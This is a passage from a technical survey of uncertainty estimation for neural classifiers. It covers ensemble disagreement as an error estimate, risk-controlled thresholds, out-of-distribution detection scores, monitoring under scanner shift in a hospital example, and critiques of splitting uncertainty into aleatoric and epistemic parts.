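| What differed between runs | Test error | Disagreement | Vote calibration error, 100 networks | Vote calibration error, 5 networks |
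|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Training data | 34.1% | 35.4% | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Starting weights | 33.7% | 30.7% | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Order of the data | 33.5% | 30.2% | 0.10 | 0.28 |

The vote calibration error sums, over all classes, the gaps between a class's vote share and how often that class is correct. Jiang and colleagues proved that the difference between average disagreement and average error can't exceed this sum. The votes of 100 networks were fairly well calibrated, but those of five were not, so a vote ratio from an ordinary ensemble shouldn't be read as an error rate. A single pair of networks can still give a good estimate of average error, because disagreement varies little from pair to pair.

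Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, objected that the argument is circular, because the votes must be calibrated on the same data whose error rate we want to know. Checking that calibration takes labels, and with labels we could count the errors directly. Jiang and colleagues added this caveat to their final version. Kirsch and Gal also showed that the theorem holds without an ensemble, since it amounts to little more than the statement that a calibrated model's expected error equals its actual error. In their tests with 25 networks, even on familiar images, calibration got worse as disagreement rose, which is when a warning matters most. Averaged probabilities were better calibrated than votes.

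Their objection to the theory is correct, but it doesn't refute the observation. In the same tests, the actual error rose almost linearly with disagreement, and the calibration errors didn't explain why. Later work has mostly narrowed the claim. *It's an Alignment, Not a Trade-off* (2023) derives the equality from a theory of bias and variance, but again assumes calibration. *Inconsistency, Instability, and Generalization Gap of Deep Neural Network Training* (2023) notes that the evidence came from networks trained to zero training error. *Beyond Top-Class Agreement* (2023) replaces votes with divergences between the full probability vectors.

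The equality can fail when models make the same mistakes. In *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026), three language models graded about 1,000 answers as pass or fail. They made 154, 159 and 169 errors, an average error rate of 16%. All three were wrong on 89 answers, and at least two disagreed on 155. If each disagreement was a two-to-one split, an average pair differed on only 103 answers, or 10%, so disagreement would have understated the error rate by about a third. For comparing models on code, *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) treats disagreement as a strong reason to examine a case and agreement as weak evidence of correctness.

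### Thresholds with a guarantee

With labelled data, a hospital need not rely on its scores being calibrated. Suppose it wants at most 5% errors among the scans the system answers, and has 1,000 labelled scans that were not used for training or for fitting the temperature. If it raises the threshold until 5% of the answered scans in this set are wrong, the true error rate at that threshold is as likely to be above 5% as below it. Choosing the most favourable threshold makes an error rate above 5% even more likely.

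Selection with guaranteed risk, which Geifman and El-Yaniv introduced in 2017, replaces the observed error rate with an upper confidence limit. It tries a series of thresholds, about ten for 1,000 scans, and keeps the one with the highest coverage whose limit is below the target. To be 95% sure of the final choice, it divides the 5% chance of failure among the ten checks, so each limit has to hold with 99.5% confidence. Four of the checks might look like this:

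| Threshold on the ratio | Scans answered | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 500 | 11 | 2.2% | 4.5% |
| 0.15 | 550 | 14 | 2.5% | 4.8% |
| 0.20 | 600 | 18 | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| 0.30 | 700 | 35 | 5.0% | 7.5% |

The hospital should choose 0.15, which gives a coverage of 55%. If it had committed to 0.20 before looking at the labels, it would have needed only one check at 95% confidence. The limit would have been 4.4%, and the hospital could have answered 50 more scans per 1,000.

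This calculation doesn't require the score to be a probability, so the hospital could use entropy, mutual information or votes and get the same guarantee, which comes from the labels. A worse score only means that the system answers fewer scans. The guarantee applies to the average error rate over all answered scans, so the rate for one group of patients may be well above 5%.

Conformal risk control, published by Angelopoulos and colleagues in 2022, suits a slightly different target: the share of all scans that the system answers wrongly. This share can only grow as the threshold rises, which the method requires. With n held-out scans and a target α, the hospital takes the highest threshold at which

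$$\frac{\text{errors} + 1}{n + 1} \le \alpha$$

For a target of 3% and 1,000 scans, this rule allows 29 errors, which puts the threshold somewhere between 0.20 and 0.30. The rule is more permissive partly because its 3% guarantee holds on average over possible held-out sets, rather than with 95% confidence for the one the hospital has. It also counts referred scans in the denominator, so a system that answers 650 scans and gets 29 wrong meets the 3% target even though 4.5% of its answers are wrong.

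Conformal prediction, an older method, returns a set of classes that contains the right one at a chosen rate. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ruijs, Kosiakova and Javed (2026) compared it with dropout on photographs of clothing and found that it kept to the chosen rate, while the more accurate of their two networks was markedly overconfident. The rate applies to all the sets together, so a hospital that accepts every scan whose set holds a single class may see more errors than the rate implies.

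These guarantees hold only if the held-out scans are correctly labelled and come from the same source as the scans the system will be used on. In *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications*, Saran, Ghanbari and Ohler (2026) point out that labels in genomics are often noisy or missing, for example when a laboratory applies a model to a newly sequenced virus.

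## Experiments under distribution shift

When a hospital replaces its scanner, new scans come from a different source than the scans used to set its uncertainty threshold, so its guarantee on the error rate no longer holds. The uncertainty score may not rise on scans unlike the training data, leaving the system unable to flag them. The error rate among accepted scans may also increase, even if the score rises on most of the unusual scans.

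Experiments on flagging mostly use foreign images, which show classes the network has never learned, so every answer is wrong. An example is a house number given to a classifier of animals and vehicles. Experiments on error rates need shifted images, which show familiar classes in a new form, for example blurred or taken with another camera, so a right answer still exists.

### Mutual information against other measures of disagreement

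Hofman and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and tested whether disagreement among sampled predictions could distinguish CIFAR-10 images from those in CIFAR-100 (other objects), Places365 (scenes) and SVHN (house numbers). The predictions came from either 20 dropout samples or five separate networks. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Foreign images | Samples | Mutual information | Brier epistemic part | Zero-one epistemic part |
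|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Dropout | 0.829 | 0.822 | 0.702 |
| CIFAR-100 | Ensemble | 0.860 | 0.852 | 0.762 |
| Places365 | Dropout | 0.837 | 0.828 | 0.714 |
| Places365 | Ensemble | 0.856 | 0.846 | 0.758 |
| SVHN | Dropout | 0.835 | 0.830 | 0.701 |
| SVHN | Ensemble | 0.872 | 0.868 | 0.776 |

The zero-one measure did best at choosing labels but does worst here, because it can't rank out-of-distribution images for which the sampled predictions give the same class but different probabilities for it. House numbers were hardly easier to detect than CIFAR-100 images, although they look much less like CIFAR-10.

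The Brier part also failed with a pretrained ImageNet network, which has a thousand classes. On house numbers, dropout gave an AUROC of 0.969 for mutual information, 0.857 for the zero-one part and only 0.580 for the Brier part. The number of classes probably explains this. Suppose a foreign image has a mean probability of 0.001 for each class, and each class's probability switches between 0 and 0.002 from sample to sample. The Brier part is only 0.001, but mutual information is 1 bit. A familiar image whose two likely classes switch between 0.4 and 0.6 has a Brier part of 0.02 and mutual information of 0.03 bits. The Brier part therefore wrongly ranks the familiar image as more foreign.

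Hofman and colleagues conclude that mutual information is the best measure for this task, but warn that its lead may depend on the kind of shift. In their tables, they compare only epistemic components of uncertainty, leaving out predictive entropy and the mean-probability variation ratio. Their results therefore don't show that a system should use mutual information instead of either.

### Entropy often does better

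Schweighofer and colleagues included entropy when they tested ensembles of ten networks on 16 pairs of in-distribution and out-of-distribution datasets, such as CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100. Measures of total and aleatoric uncertainty did better on average than epistemic measures. An epistemic measure did best on only one pair, small ImageNet images with images of house numbers.

The simplest explanation for the different conclusions is that the teams compared different sets of measures, since mutual information can outperform other measures of disagreement and still do worse than entropy. Architecture doesn't explain the difference, because both teams used a ResNet-18 on small images, and Schweighofer and colleagues saw the same general trend with two other architectures. The number of samples doesn't explain it either, because their ensembles were twice as large as the other team's, which should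 have helped mutual information by reducing its small-sample bias.

Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found the same result on larger images. They trained five ResNet-50 networks on 200 ImageNet classes and tested them on nine out-of-distribution datasets, including plants and animals from iNaturalist, frames from bowel examinations, and noise. One dataset, Near-ImageNet-200, contained classes similar to the training classes.

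| Score | Average of nine collections | Near-ImageNet-200 | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of one network | 0.860 | 0.782 | 0.896 |
| Mean-probability variation ratio | 0.867 | 0.793 | 0.900 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.882 | 0.797 | 0.911 |
| Expected entropy | 0.881 | 0.798 | 0.917 |
| Mutual information | 0.835 | 0.779 | 0.820 |
| Average energy | 0.902 | 0.776 | 0.924 |

On average, the mutual information of five networks was a worse detector than the entropy of a single network. Predictive entropy also outperformed the variation ratio, probably because it depends on how the probability is spread over the less likely classes. A network may spread its probability over dozens of classes when an image is unfamiliar, but usually over only two or three when a familiar image is ambiguous.

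Xia and Bouganis attribute the weakness of mutual information to the success of expected entropy. Networks disagree strongly only when they are confident in different answers, and on most out-of-distribution images each network was unsure. If all five networks spread their probability evenly over the same 20 classes for an unknown plant, predictive entropy is 4.32 bits and mutual information is zero. If three of them are certain that a familiar photograph shows a wolf and two are certain it shows a husky, both measures are 0.97 bits. Predictive entropy therefore correctly ranks the plant as more unusual than the dog, while mutual information reverses the order.

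This also explains exceptions such as ImageNet-O, where mutual information did best. Its makers had filled it with foreign images on which a trained network was confident. On CIFAR-10 images with artificial blur, noise and similar damage, Schweighofer and colleagues found that epistemic measures separated damaged images from clean ones better than entropy did at intermediate severity, and equally well at the highest. Mild damage may leave each network fairly confident while pushing some towards different classes. The distance of the shift therefore matters less than whether individual networks remain confident, although this doesn't obviously explain why house numbers were the exception among the 16 pairs.

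The choice of measure also matters more on unfamiliar data. Schweighofer and colleagues found groups of measures that ranked CIFAR-10 test images almost identically, but on out-of-distribution images of scenes, most of the correlations between these measures were very low. Wang and colleagues likewise found clearer differences between set-based and distribution-based scores in out-of-distribution detection than in selective prediction.

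Energy, the score with the best average in the table, doesn't use the softmax probabilities. It is minus the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of a network's raw class scores, so it is high when all the raw scores are low. Raw scores of 10 and 8 give the same softmax probabilities as 2 and 0, about 0.88 and 0.12, but their energies are −10.1 and −2.1. The softmax discards this difference, so drawing more softmax samples can't recover it. A single network's energy averaged 0.886, slightly more than the predictive entropy of all five networks. It was weaker on the near collection, at 0.760.

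A score with a good AUROC can still make many mistakes at any one cutoff. For iNaturalist, Xia and Bouganis set the cutoff so that 95% of one group was classified correctly. The share of the other group that was misclassified was then 57% with predictive entropy, 90% with mutual information and 40% with average energy. When the main aim is to flag foreign images, a better starting point is a score built for that purpose, such as energy or the feature-based methods that Gillis and Trappenberg rate highly. These are conceptually closer to the density ratio, which is the optimal detector.

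### Disagreement after accounting for each network's uncertainty

Ensembles disagree more on shifted images, but Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) found little evidence that this extra disagreement adds to the warning given by the individual networks' uncertainty. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, they tested ten ensembles on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, measuring disagreement by the Brier epistemic part. When they compared familiar and shifted images on which the networks had the same average uncertainty, disagreement was nearly the same in both groups. The differences were either a few percentage points at most or not statistically significant.

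Overall disagreement can rise even if it stays the same for each kind of image. Suppose disagreement is 0.02 for clear images and 0.10 for unclear ones, in both the old data and the new. If 80% of the old images are clear, the average is 0.036. If only 40% of the new images are clear, it is 0.068. Disagreement almost doubles only because more images are unclear, which the average uncertainty of the separate networks would have shown anyway.

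Xia and Bouganis independently found much the same pattern for mutual information on out-of-distribution images, except on a texture dataset, where the networks disagreed slightly more than expected. This pattern counts against the idea that networks disagree mainly because they lack training data. If they did, they should disagree more on a shifted image than on a familiar image for which their individual predictions are equally uncertain.

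Abe and colleagues also compared an ensemble of four small networks with one larger network. The two had almost the same Brier loss, and both did better than a single small network on largely the same images. A team that wants better uncertainty signals could therefore use its computation for a larger network instead of more sampled predictions.

### Blended digits and adversarial images

Most benchmarks consist of carefully chosen photographs, few of which are ambiguous. Smith and Gal made ambiguous images by blending pairs of handwritten digits in two ways. The first averages the pixels of a 1 and a 7, which lays one faintly over the other and looks like nothing in the training data. The second uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and rebuilds it from them. Averaging the numbers for the 1 and the 7 and then rebuilding gives a plausible digit that could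 be either.

Predictive entropy was high wherever the class was ambiguous, both in blends that followed a path of plausible digits and in pixel blends. Mutual information stayed roughly constant along the path of plausible digits but peaked in the middle of the pixel blends. Halfway blends of 3,000 random pairs confirmed that mutual information, but not entropy, could be used to distinguish the two kinds.

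Smith and Gal argued that a detector based on entropy would raise false alarms on ambiguous but familiar images, and speculated that earlier studies had missed this because their tests contained too few such images. Kirsch, Mukhoti and colleagues made a similar case against entropy in 2021. The benchmark results fit this argument, since Schweighofer and colleagues suggest that entropy may have done so well because their datasets had little noise.

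An entropy cutoff can flag many ambiguous familiar inputs along with the shifted ones. Suppose a clinic receives 10,000 familiar scans and 100 foreign ones, and the cutoff catches 80 of the foreign scans and every familiar scan that is too blurred to read. If 1% of the familiar scans are blurred, 80 of the 180 flagged scans are foreign, or 44%. If 10% are blurred, the share falls to 7%. This is a problem if an engineer uses the flags to detect a change in the scanner, but not if every flagged scan goes to a radiologist, who should see the blurred ones too.

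Mutual information can also fail to flag inputs far from the training data. Smith and Gal used an autoencoder that represented each image with only two numbers, so they could map all the images it could produce and measure a dropout network's uncertainty at each point. Far from the training digits they found "holes", where the network confidently classified meaningless shapes, including one it called a 2. In other distant regions, entropy was high but mutual information was low. Pooling samples from several dropout networks with different starting weights closed some of the holes.

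Attackers can search for such holes. An adversarial image is an ordinary image with small changes, often invisible to people, that an attacker has computed to make the network choose a wrong class. Smith and Gal attacked a classifier of cat and dog photographs and tested whether uncertainty could separate the altered images from ordinary and noisy ones. They used 20 samples, with dropout only near the end of the network. These are the AUROCs for the weaker of two attack strengths:

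| Attack | Entropy, dropout off | Predictive entropy, dropout on | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient (one step) | 0.439 | 0.426 | 0.557 |
| Basic iterative (many small steps) | 0.322 | 0.071 | 0.728 |
| Momentum iterative | 0.347 | 0.048 | 0.657 |

An AUROC of 0.048 is far worse than guessing: the altered image had the lower entropy in about 95% of pairs, because the attack pushed the probability of the wrong class close to 1. With two classes, the mean-probability variation ratio would do just as badly. An engineer could reverse the rule and flag low entropy, but an attacker who knew this could stop the attack as soon as the predicted class changed.

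Mutual information was the only useful score, but it was weak. Among the fast-gradient images that changed the network's prediction, mutual information had an AUROC of 0.497, no better than chance. Smith and Gal don't consider dropout a convincing defence.

### Mutual information shrinks in larger models

Disagreement also depends on how much averaging goes into each sample. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, trained 24 networks on CIFAR-10 and divided them into equal groups, in configurations ranging from 12 groups of two to 2 groups of twelve. He treated each group's average prediction as one sample and measured the mutual information between groups.

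In Kirsch's experiment, larger groups of networks gave lower mutual information, because averages vary less than individual predictions. For example, if four networks give a scan tumour probabilities of 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1, their mutual information is 0.53 bits. If we pair each 0.9 with a 0.1, both pairs average 0.5, so the mutual information between them is zero. The mean prediction and predictive entropy haven't changed, but the disagreement is now inside the pairs. When predictions are fairly close together, groups of six should have roughly a sixth of the mutual information of single networks. The experiment's AUROC for detecting house numbers also fell slowly as the groups grew.

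Widening single networks had a similar effect. Kirsch trained ensembles of ten simple networks on handwritten digits and increased the number of units in a hidden layer. Accuracy stayed about the same, while mutual information fell on both the digits and unfamiliar images of clothing and house numbers. The AUROC for separating clothing from digits still rose slightly, perhaps because mutual information fell most on the digits. In similar networks trained on CIFAR-10, Fellaji and Pennerath had found that detection became significantly worse.

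A wider model may still rank predictions usefully by uncertainty but make an old threshold useless. A hospital that upgrades its models therefore has to set its threshold again, even if the scanner and the patients stay the same.

Kirsch suggests that a wide network acts as a hidden ensemble, averaging over many parts that would disagree if we could read them separately. To test this, he extracted ten overlapping subnetworks from one wide digit network, chosen to be accurate but different from one another. Together they recovered most of the mutual information of ten separately trained wide networks, but their predictive entropy was worse at detecting clothing images than the original network's entropy. Splitting up pretrained image models also gave mixed results. Kirsch acknowledges that the experiments are consistent with his explanation but don't prove it.

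### A threshold carried over to new data

An uncertainty score can rise on shifted images and still understate how many errors the network makes on them. In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues tested this by corrupting test images at increasing strengths and measuring the accuracy and calibration of dropout, ensembles, temperature scaling and several other methods. Their study became a standard comparison. Calibration generally worsened as the corruption grew, and good calibration on unshifted data did not guarantee good calibration after a shift. A temperature fitted on clean images lost much of its benefit on corrupted ones. Ensembles performed best overall, and a few networks were enough for most of the gain.

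Abe and colleagues accept that ensembles outperform their members, but dispute that they are especially robust to distribution shift. They tested networks on newly collected versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, on photographs of the same classes from another source, and on corrupted images. Across single networks, performance on familiar data predicts performance on shifted data quite well. Ensembles followed the same relationship for accuracy, log loss, Brier loss and calibration error. An ensemble makes fewer errors after a shift mainly because it made fewer before, so there is little reason to expect a threshold set before the shift to work better afterward with an ensemble than with an equally accurate single network.

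In 2021 Band and colleagues extended the retinal benchmark by training networks on photographs of American patients and testing them on photographs of Indian patients. A change of country can alter both the camera and the mix of patients. In a separate test, the researchers left the most severe cases out of the training data and used them only for evaluation. These cases are also unfamiliar, but many of them presumably look more clearly diseased than anything in the training set, so a network may classify them correctly with low uncertainty.

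How the error rate changes at a fixed threshold depends on whether the scores rise along with the errors. Take the hospital that wanted at most 5% errors and chose a mean-probability ratio of 0.15 as its cutoff. On its old scanner, it answered 550 of 1,000 scans and got 14 wrong. Here are two things that could happen with a new one:

| | Ratio below 0.05 | Ratio from 0.05 to 0.15 | Scans answered | Error rate |
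|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old scanner | 400 scans, 4 errors | 150 scans, 10 errors | 550 | 2.5% |
| New scanner, scores rise | 200 scans, 2 errors | 150 scans, 10 errors | 350 | 3.4% |
| New scanner, scores stay low | 400 scans, 20 errors | 150 scans, 30 errors | 550 | 9.1% |

If the ratios rise, a scan with a given ratio is as likely to be wrong as before, but fewer scans have very low ratios. The hospital refers 200 more scans per 1,000. Its error rate rises slightly because more of the accepted scans are now close to the threshold, but it still meets its target. If the ratios stay low, the workload looks normal while the error rate more than triples.

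### Monitoring and resetting the threshold

A hospital can monitor the share of referred scans without any labels. In the first case, this share jumps from 45% to 65%. Over 200 scans, chance moves it by about 3.5 percentage points, so a sample that size would make the jump obvious. In the second case, the share stays at 45%, and an alarm based on it would not go off. Comparing two networks' answers doesn't solve the problem either, because disagreement matches the error rate only if the votes are calibrated on the new data.

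Detecting the second case requires labels. Suppose radiologists check 100 randomly chosen accepted scans every month, and the hospital investigates if they find six or more errors. This would raise a false alarm in about 4% of months at the old error rate, and would detect the new rate in about 90% of months. The hospital should also check each scanner separately. If half of the scans came from the old machine and half from the new one, the overall error rate would be 5.8%, which is only slightly above the limit even though one machine is well over it.

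Once the hospital knows about the problem, it can label 1,000 scans from the new machine and choose a new cutoff using the same confidence limits as before. At the old cutoff, 50 of the 550 answered scans are wrong. Suppose that at a cutoff of 0.03, the system answers 300 scans and gets five wrong. The observed error rate is 1.7%, and the upper limit is about 4.6%. This meets the hospital's 5% target again, but the system now answers 30% of scans instead of 55%.

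Fitting a new temperature on the same labels would let the hospital read the ratios as error rates again, but for one network with two classes it can't restore the lost coverage. That takes a better ranking or a more accurate network, which the 1,000 new labels could help to train. The hospital would then need more labelled scans to set the threshold, since a network tends to make fewer errors on scans it was trained on. If even the scans with the lowest ratios have an error rate of 6%, the hospital is unlikely to find a cutoff that meets its target, and it should refer every scan from the new machine until it has retrained the network.

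## Tests of whether mutual information isolates the model's ignorance

Retraining a model on scans from a hospital's new machine removes only the errors caused by having too few such scans in the training data. More labels won't help if the images are too blurred for anyone to read. Mutual information is meant to distinguish these two problems. It is predictive entropy minus expected entropy, which should remove the noise and leave the model's ignorance. This works in an idealised case but often fails with samples from real networks.

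In the idealised case, a hospital estimates the tumour probability p for one kind of scan by counting tumours among n labelled examples. The variance of that estimate is about p(1 − p)/n. For two classes, the variance approximation of mutual information then becomes

$$I \;\approx\; \frac{\operatorname{Var}[p]}{2p(1-p)} \;\approx\; \frac{1}{2n}\ \text{nats}$$

and the noise cancels. With 50 labelled scans, mutual information is about 0.014 bits whether p is 0.5 or 0.2, although expected entropy is about 1 bit in the first case and 0.7 in the second. The score depends only on the number of relevant labels.

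### Requirements that the measures break

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, listed properties that uncertainty measures should have and looked for two-class counterexamples. Two of their cases are used below. In the "even spread", the sampled tumour probabilities are spread uniformly from 0 to 1. In the "split", half of them are 0 and half are 1.

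| Requirement | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic uncertainty is highest under complete ignorance | Even spread | Mutual information is 0.28 bits, against 1 bit for the split |
| Total uncertainty rises when samples move apart around the same mean | Even spread, then split | Predictive entropy is 1 bit for both |
| Epistemic uncertainty stays the same when all samples shift equally | Range of 0.3–0.7 shifted to 0.45–0.85 | Mutual information rises from 0.039 to 0.043 bits |
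| The noise estimate doesn't depend on what the model has yet to learn | Even spread, no data seen | Expected entropy is 0.72 bits, though the true noise could be anything from 0 to 1 |

Wimmer and colleagues give 0.08 bits for the shifted range, which is too high, but mutual information does rise.

They also require epistemic uncertainty to rise when samples move apart around the same mean. Mutual information meets this requirement, because moving the samples apart around a fixed mean only shifts uncertainty from expected entropy to mutual information. They state that it fails, but their example compares samples at 0.45 and 0.95 with the even spread. The means are 0.7 and 0.5, so the requirement doesn't apply.

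The rule that a measure must rise when samples move apart around the same mean also conflicts with the requirement that complete ignorance, represented by an even spread of probabilities from 0 to 1, score highest. Suppose we replace each sampled probability p with 1 with probability p, and with 0 otherwise. This moves the samples outward, keeps their mean, and turns the even spread into a split with half the samples at 0 and half at 1. A measure that follows the rule must therefore score the split higher than the even spread.

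Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2023), in *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty*, argue that a split between two opposite predictions should get the highest score. They imagine a machine whose button always lights the same lamp, either red or green, but nobody has pressed it yet. The two candidate predictions differ as much as possible, and one press would show which is right. They argue that, for predicting an outcome, how much the candidate models' predictions differ matters and the number of candidates does not.

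The requirement that the measure stay the same when the predictions shift is also debatable. Under log loss, mistaking a probability of 0.01 for 0.02 increases the expected loss more than mistaking 0.50 for 0.51, so a team that evaluates with log loss would want a measure that depends on where the predictions lie. The epistemic part of the Brier score, a sum of variances, does meet the requirement.

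The objection to expected entropy is harder to answer. Before a fair coin has been tossed, an ideal learner is maximally uncertain about the next toss and maximally ignorant of the coin's bias, so total and epistemic uncertainty are both 1 bit if they share a scale. Their difference, which is supposed to measure the noise, is zero. After thousands of tosses the ignorance is gone and the difference is 1 bit, although the coin hasn't changed. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that, while data are scarce, the difference between ideal measures is at best a lower bound on the true noise. Expected entropy is neither a lower nor an upper bound. When all biases are equally likely, it is 0.72 bits, which is too low for a fair coin and too high for a heavily loaded one.

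### Noise that disappears with more data

This problem shows up clearly in practice. Wimmer and colleagues trained ensembles of ten networks on growing shares of CIFAR-10 and rescaled the scores so that the maximum entropy was 1:

| Share of the training data | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.71 | 0.23 |
| 2% | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| 10% | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| 100% | 0.05 | 0.07 |

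With 1% of the data, three-quarters of the ensemble's uncertainty was attributed to noise. A team that trusted this figure would have stopped buying labels, but training on all the data removed 93% of the supposed noise. Presumably the ten networks had seen so few images that each spread its probability over several classes, in much the same way as the others. Mutual information even rose when the data doubled from 1% to 2%.

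The split also depends on how the samples are drawn. The Laplace approximation fits a bell curve around the weights of one trained network and draws new weights from that curve. On MNIST with 1% of the data, its mutual information was 0.77, while an ensemble's was 0.02. With the digits shrunk to 3×3 pixels, the ensemble attributed 98% of the uncertainty to noise and the Laplace approximation 55%. On full-size digits, the Laplace approximation largely matched the theory, with mutual information falling steadily as data grew and expected entropy staying low. But on CIFAR-10 its expected entropy fell from 0.64 to 0.05, much as the ensemble's did.

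Artificial data lets researchers check the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty against a known truth. *Uncertainty Quantification in Pairwise Difference Learning for Classification* (Belaid, Rabus and Hüllermeier, 2026) used points on a plane with a noisy centre and a sparse region. A random forest's estimate of aleatoric uncertainty was high in an empty area, where the real problem was missing data. The paper's method learns whether two examples share a class and compares each new input with every training example. Its aleatoric estimates were high in the noisy centre and its epistemic estimates were high in the sparse region, so a better learner can correct the split, at least on a simple problem.

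*Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) tests dataset size and label noise in separate experiments. It also includes an artificial example in which mutual information fails to isolate the model's ignorance. In this example, the labels had little noise on the left of the input space and a lot on the right. Mutual information from a small dropout network was too low on the right, and other sampling methods behaved similarly.

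This is partly because the same spread in sampled probabilities gives lower mutual information near 0.5 than near 0 or 1. In the idealised counting case, estimates vary more where labels are noisier, which exactly offsets this effect, but dropout's spread is not guaranteed to do the same.

Samples can also agree on a wrong probability. In 2026 work that Paplhám and colleagues summarise, Jiménez and colleagues retrained models on many datasets drawn from a known process. The standard methods captured only part of the variation among the trained models and none of their bias, which is the error in the models' average prediction.

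### Comparing the samples with one another

Schweighofer and colleagues trace the faults of mutual information to its use of the mean prediction. It averages the KL divergence from each sample to the mean, as if the mean were the truth. But for the machine with the button, the mean gives each lamp a probability of 0.5, which is wrong for both of the possible machines. They propose comparing every sample with every other:

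$$K = \frac{1}{T^2}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{s=1}^{T} \mathrm{KL}(p_t \,\|\, p_s) \;=\; I + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{s=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}(\bar p \,\|\, p_s)$$

The last term is called reverse mutual information. For input B, whose sampled predictions form two confident, opposing groups, K is 1.77 bits, the sum of 0.67 bits of mutual information and 1.10 bits of reverse mutual information.

The pairwise score, K, can distinguish between sets of samples that have the same entropy split. If half the samples are 0.2 and half are 0.8, predictive entropy is 1 bit, expected entropy is 0.72 bits and mutual information is 0.28 bits, the same as for the even spread. But K is 0.60 bits for the two groups and 0.72 bits for the even spread.

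However, K has no upper limit, so a single extreme sample can dominate it. For the split, K is infinite. Suppose four networks give a tumour a probability of 0.5 and a fifth gives it one in a million. K is then 1.6 bits. If the fifth gives one in a trillion instead, K doubles to 3.2 bits, while mutual information stays at 0.17. No hospital could collect enough data to distinguish those two probabilities, so the result of applying a threshold to K would depend on the least reliable digits of the softmax output.

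Gillis and Trappenberg also list a cost that grows with the square of the number of samples, since 100 samples make 10,000 ordered pairs. That is true of the double sum as written, but a shortcut avoids it. Schweighofer and colleagues note in their later comparison that cross-entropy is linear in its first argument, so we can average over t before doing anything else:

$$K = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{s=1}^{T}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\bar p(c)\log_2 p_s(c) \;-\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}H(p_t)$$

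This takes only T comparisons. The first term is the cross-entropy from the mean to the ensemble, which narrowly beat predictive entropy at ranking errors on photographs. Gillis and Trappenberg describe an alternative that averages the Jensen–Shannon divergence over all pairs. It can't exceed 1 bit, but it can't be computed without comparing every pair.

The pairwise score improves on mutual information in some tests, though not on predictive entropy where that matters most. These are Schweighofer and colleagues' AUROCs for finding errors on ImageNet:

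| Samples | Predictive entropy | Mutual information | Pairwise score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout in the last layer | 0.867 | 0.791 | 0.831 |
| Ten last layers on one network | 0.910 | 0.661 | 0.824 |
| Ten different pretrained networks | 0.879 | 0.808 | 0.795 |

A fourth method, which draws weights by a slow random walk, was the exception. Its epistemic scores beat its entropy.

In their later comparison, Schweighofer and colleagues also used the scores to choose images for labelling. On handwritten digits, the pairwise score was among the worst, and mutual information matched predictive entropy. On images of clothing, predictive entropy and expected entropy both beat every epistemic measure. If expected entropy measured only noise, it should have been a very poor guide to which images to label.

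### Two parts that rise and fall together

If expected entropy and mutual information measure different things, they should rank images differently. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, tested this on ImageNet for twelve methods that produce a distribution over predictions. The rank correlation between the two scores was between 0.78 and 0.99 for every method. On CIFAR-10 it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve.

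Some correlation is unavoidable because ImageNet has fewer examples of ambiguous images, which also raises networks' epistemic uncertainty about them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated this unavoidable correlation by comparing the disagreement among human labellers with the networks' epistemic uncertainty, and found a correlation of at most 0.45. This is probably an underestimate, because both quantities are noisy and noise in either one lowers a rank correlation.

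They did find that an ordinary network's uncertainty was nearly independent of the Mahalanobis score, with a correlation of 0.15. The Mahalanobis score measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training data. It was the best of their methods at detecting corrupted images, possibly because they had tuned it on the same corruptions, and its lead disappeared when the corruptions were stronger. It had no correlation with human disagreement and couldn't rank familiar images by their chance of error.

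Toure and Stephens divided mutual information by class on retinal photographs, and their results hint at something similar. On images whose true grade was 0, 1 or 3, between 40% and 51% of the mutual information was attributed to grade 2, a moderate stage that is clinically subtle. We would expect this if mutual information reflected how hard a grade is to recognise, although the model may also have lacked good examples of grade 2.

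### A benchmark with repeated human labels

The most direct test requires the true class probabilities. Paplhám and colleagues approximated them with datasets in which many people labelled each image. CIFAR-10H has about fifty labels for each of 10,000 images. The eight DCIC datasets cover subjects such as plankton, tree species and microscopy, and APPA-REAL has many age guesses for each face. The researchers could therefore compute each prediction's regret (its avoidable loss) and check how well fourteen methods identified it.

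The methods were ranked on each task, and the rankings were compared by correlation. A correlation of 1 means the methods rank in the same order on two tasks, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

| Rankings compared | CIFAR-10H | DCIC (median) | APPA-REAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret, two training runs | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| Regret and selective prediction | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Regret and foreign images (near / far) | 0.18 / 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.64 / 0.47 |
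| Regret and labelling | 0.18 | −0.06 | −0.08 |
| Foreign images (near / far) and labelling | 0.34 / 0.35 | −0.21 | 0.21 / 0.31 |

The first row rules out chance as the main explanation for the low numbers, at least on CIFAR-10H and APPA-REAL. Some methods near the top on one task were near the bottom on another, so a benchmark on unfamiliar images could lead a team to pick one of the worst methods for finding avoidable errors. In one extreme case, the Mahalanobis score ranked first at detecting corruptions but was useless for ranking familiar images.

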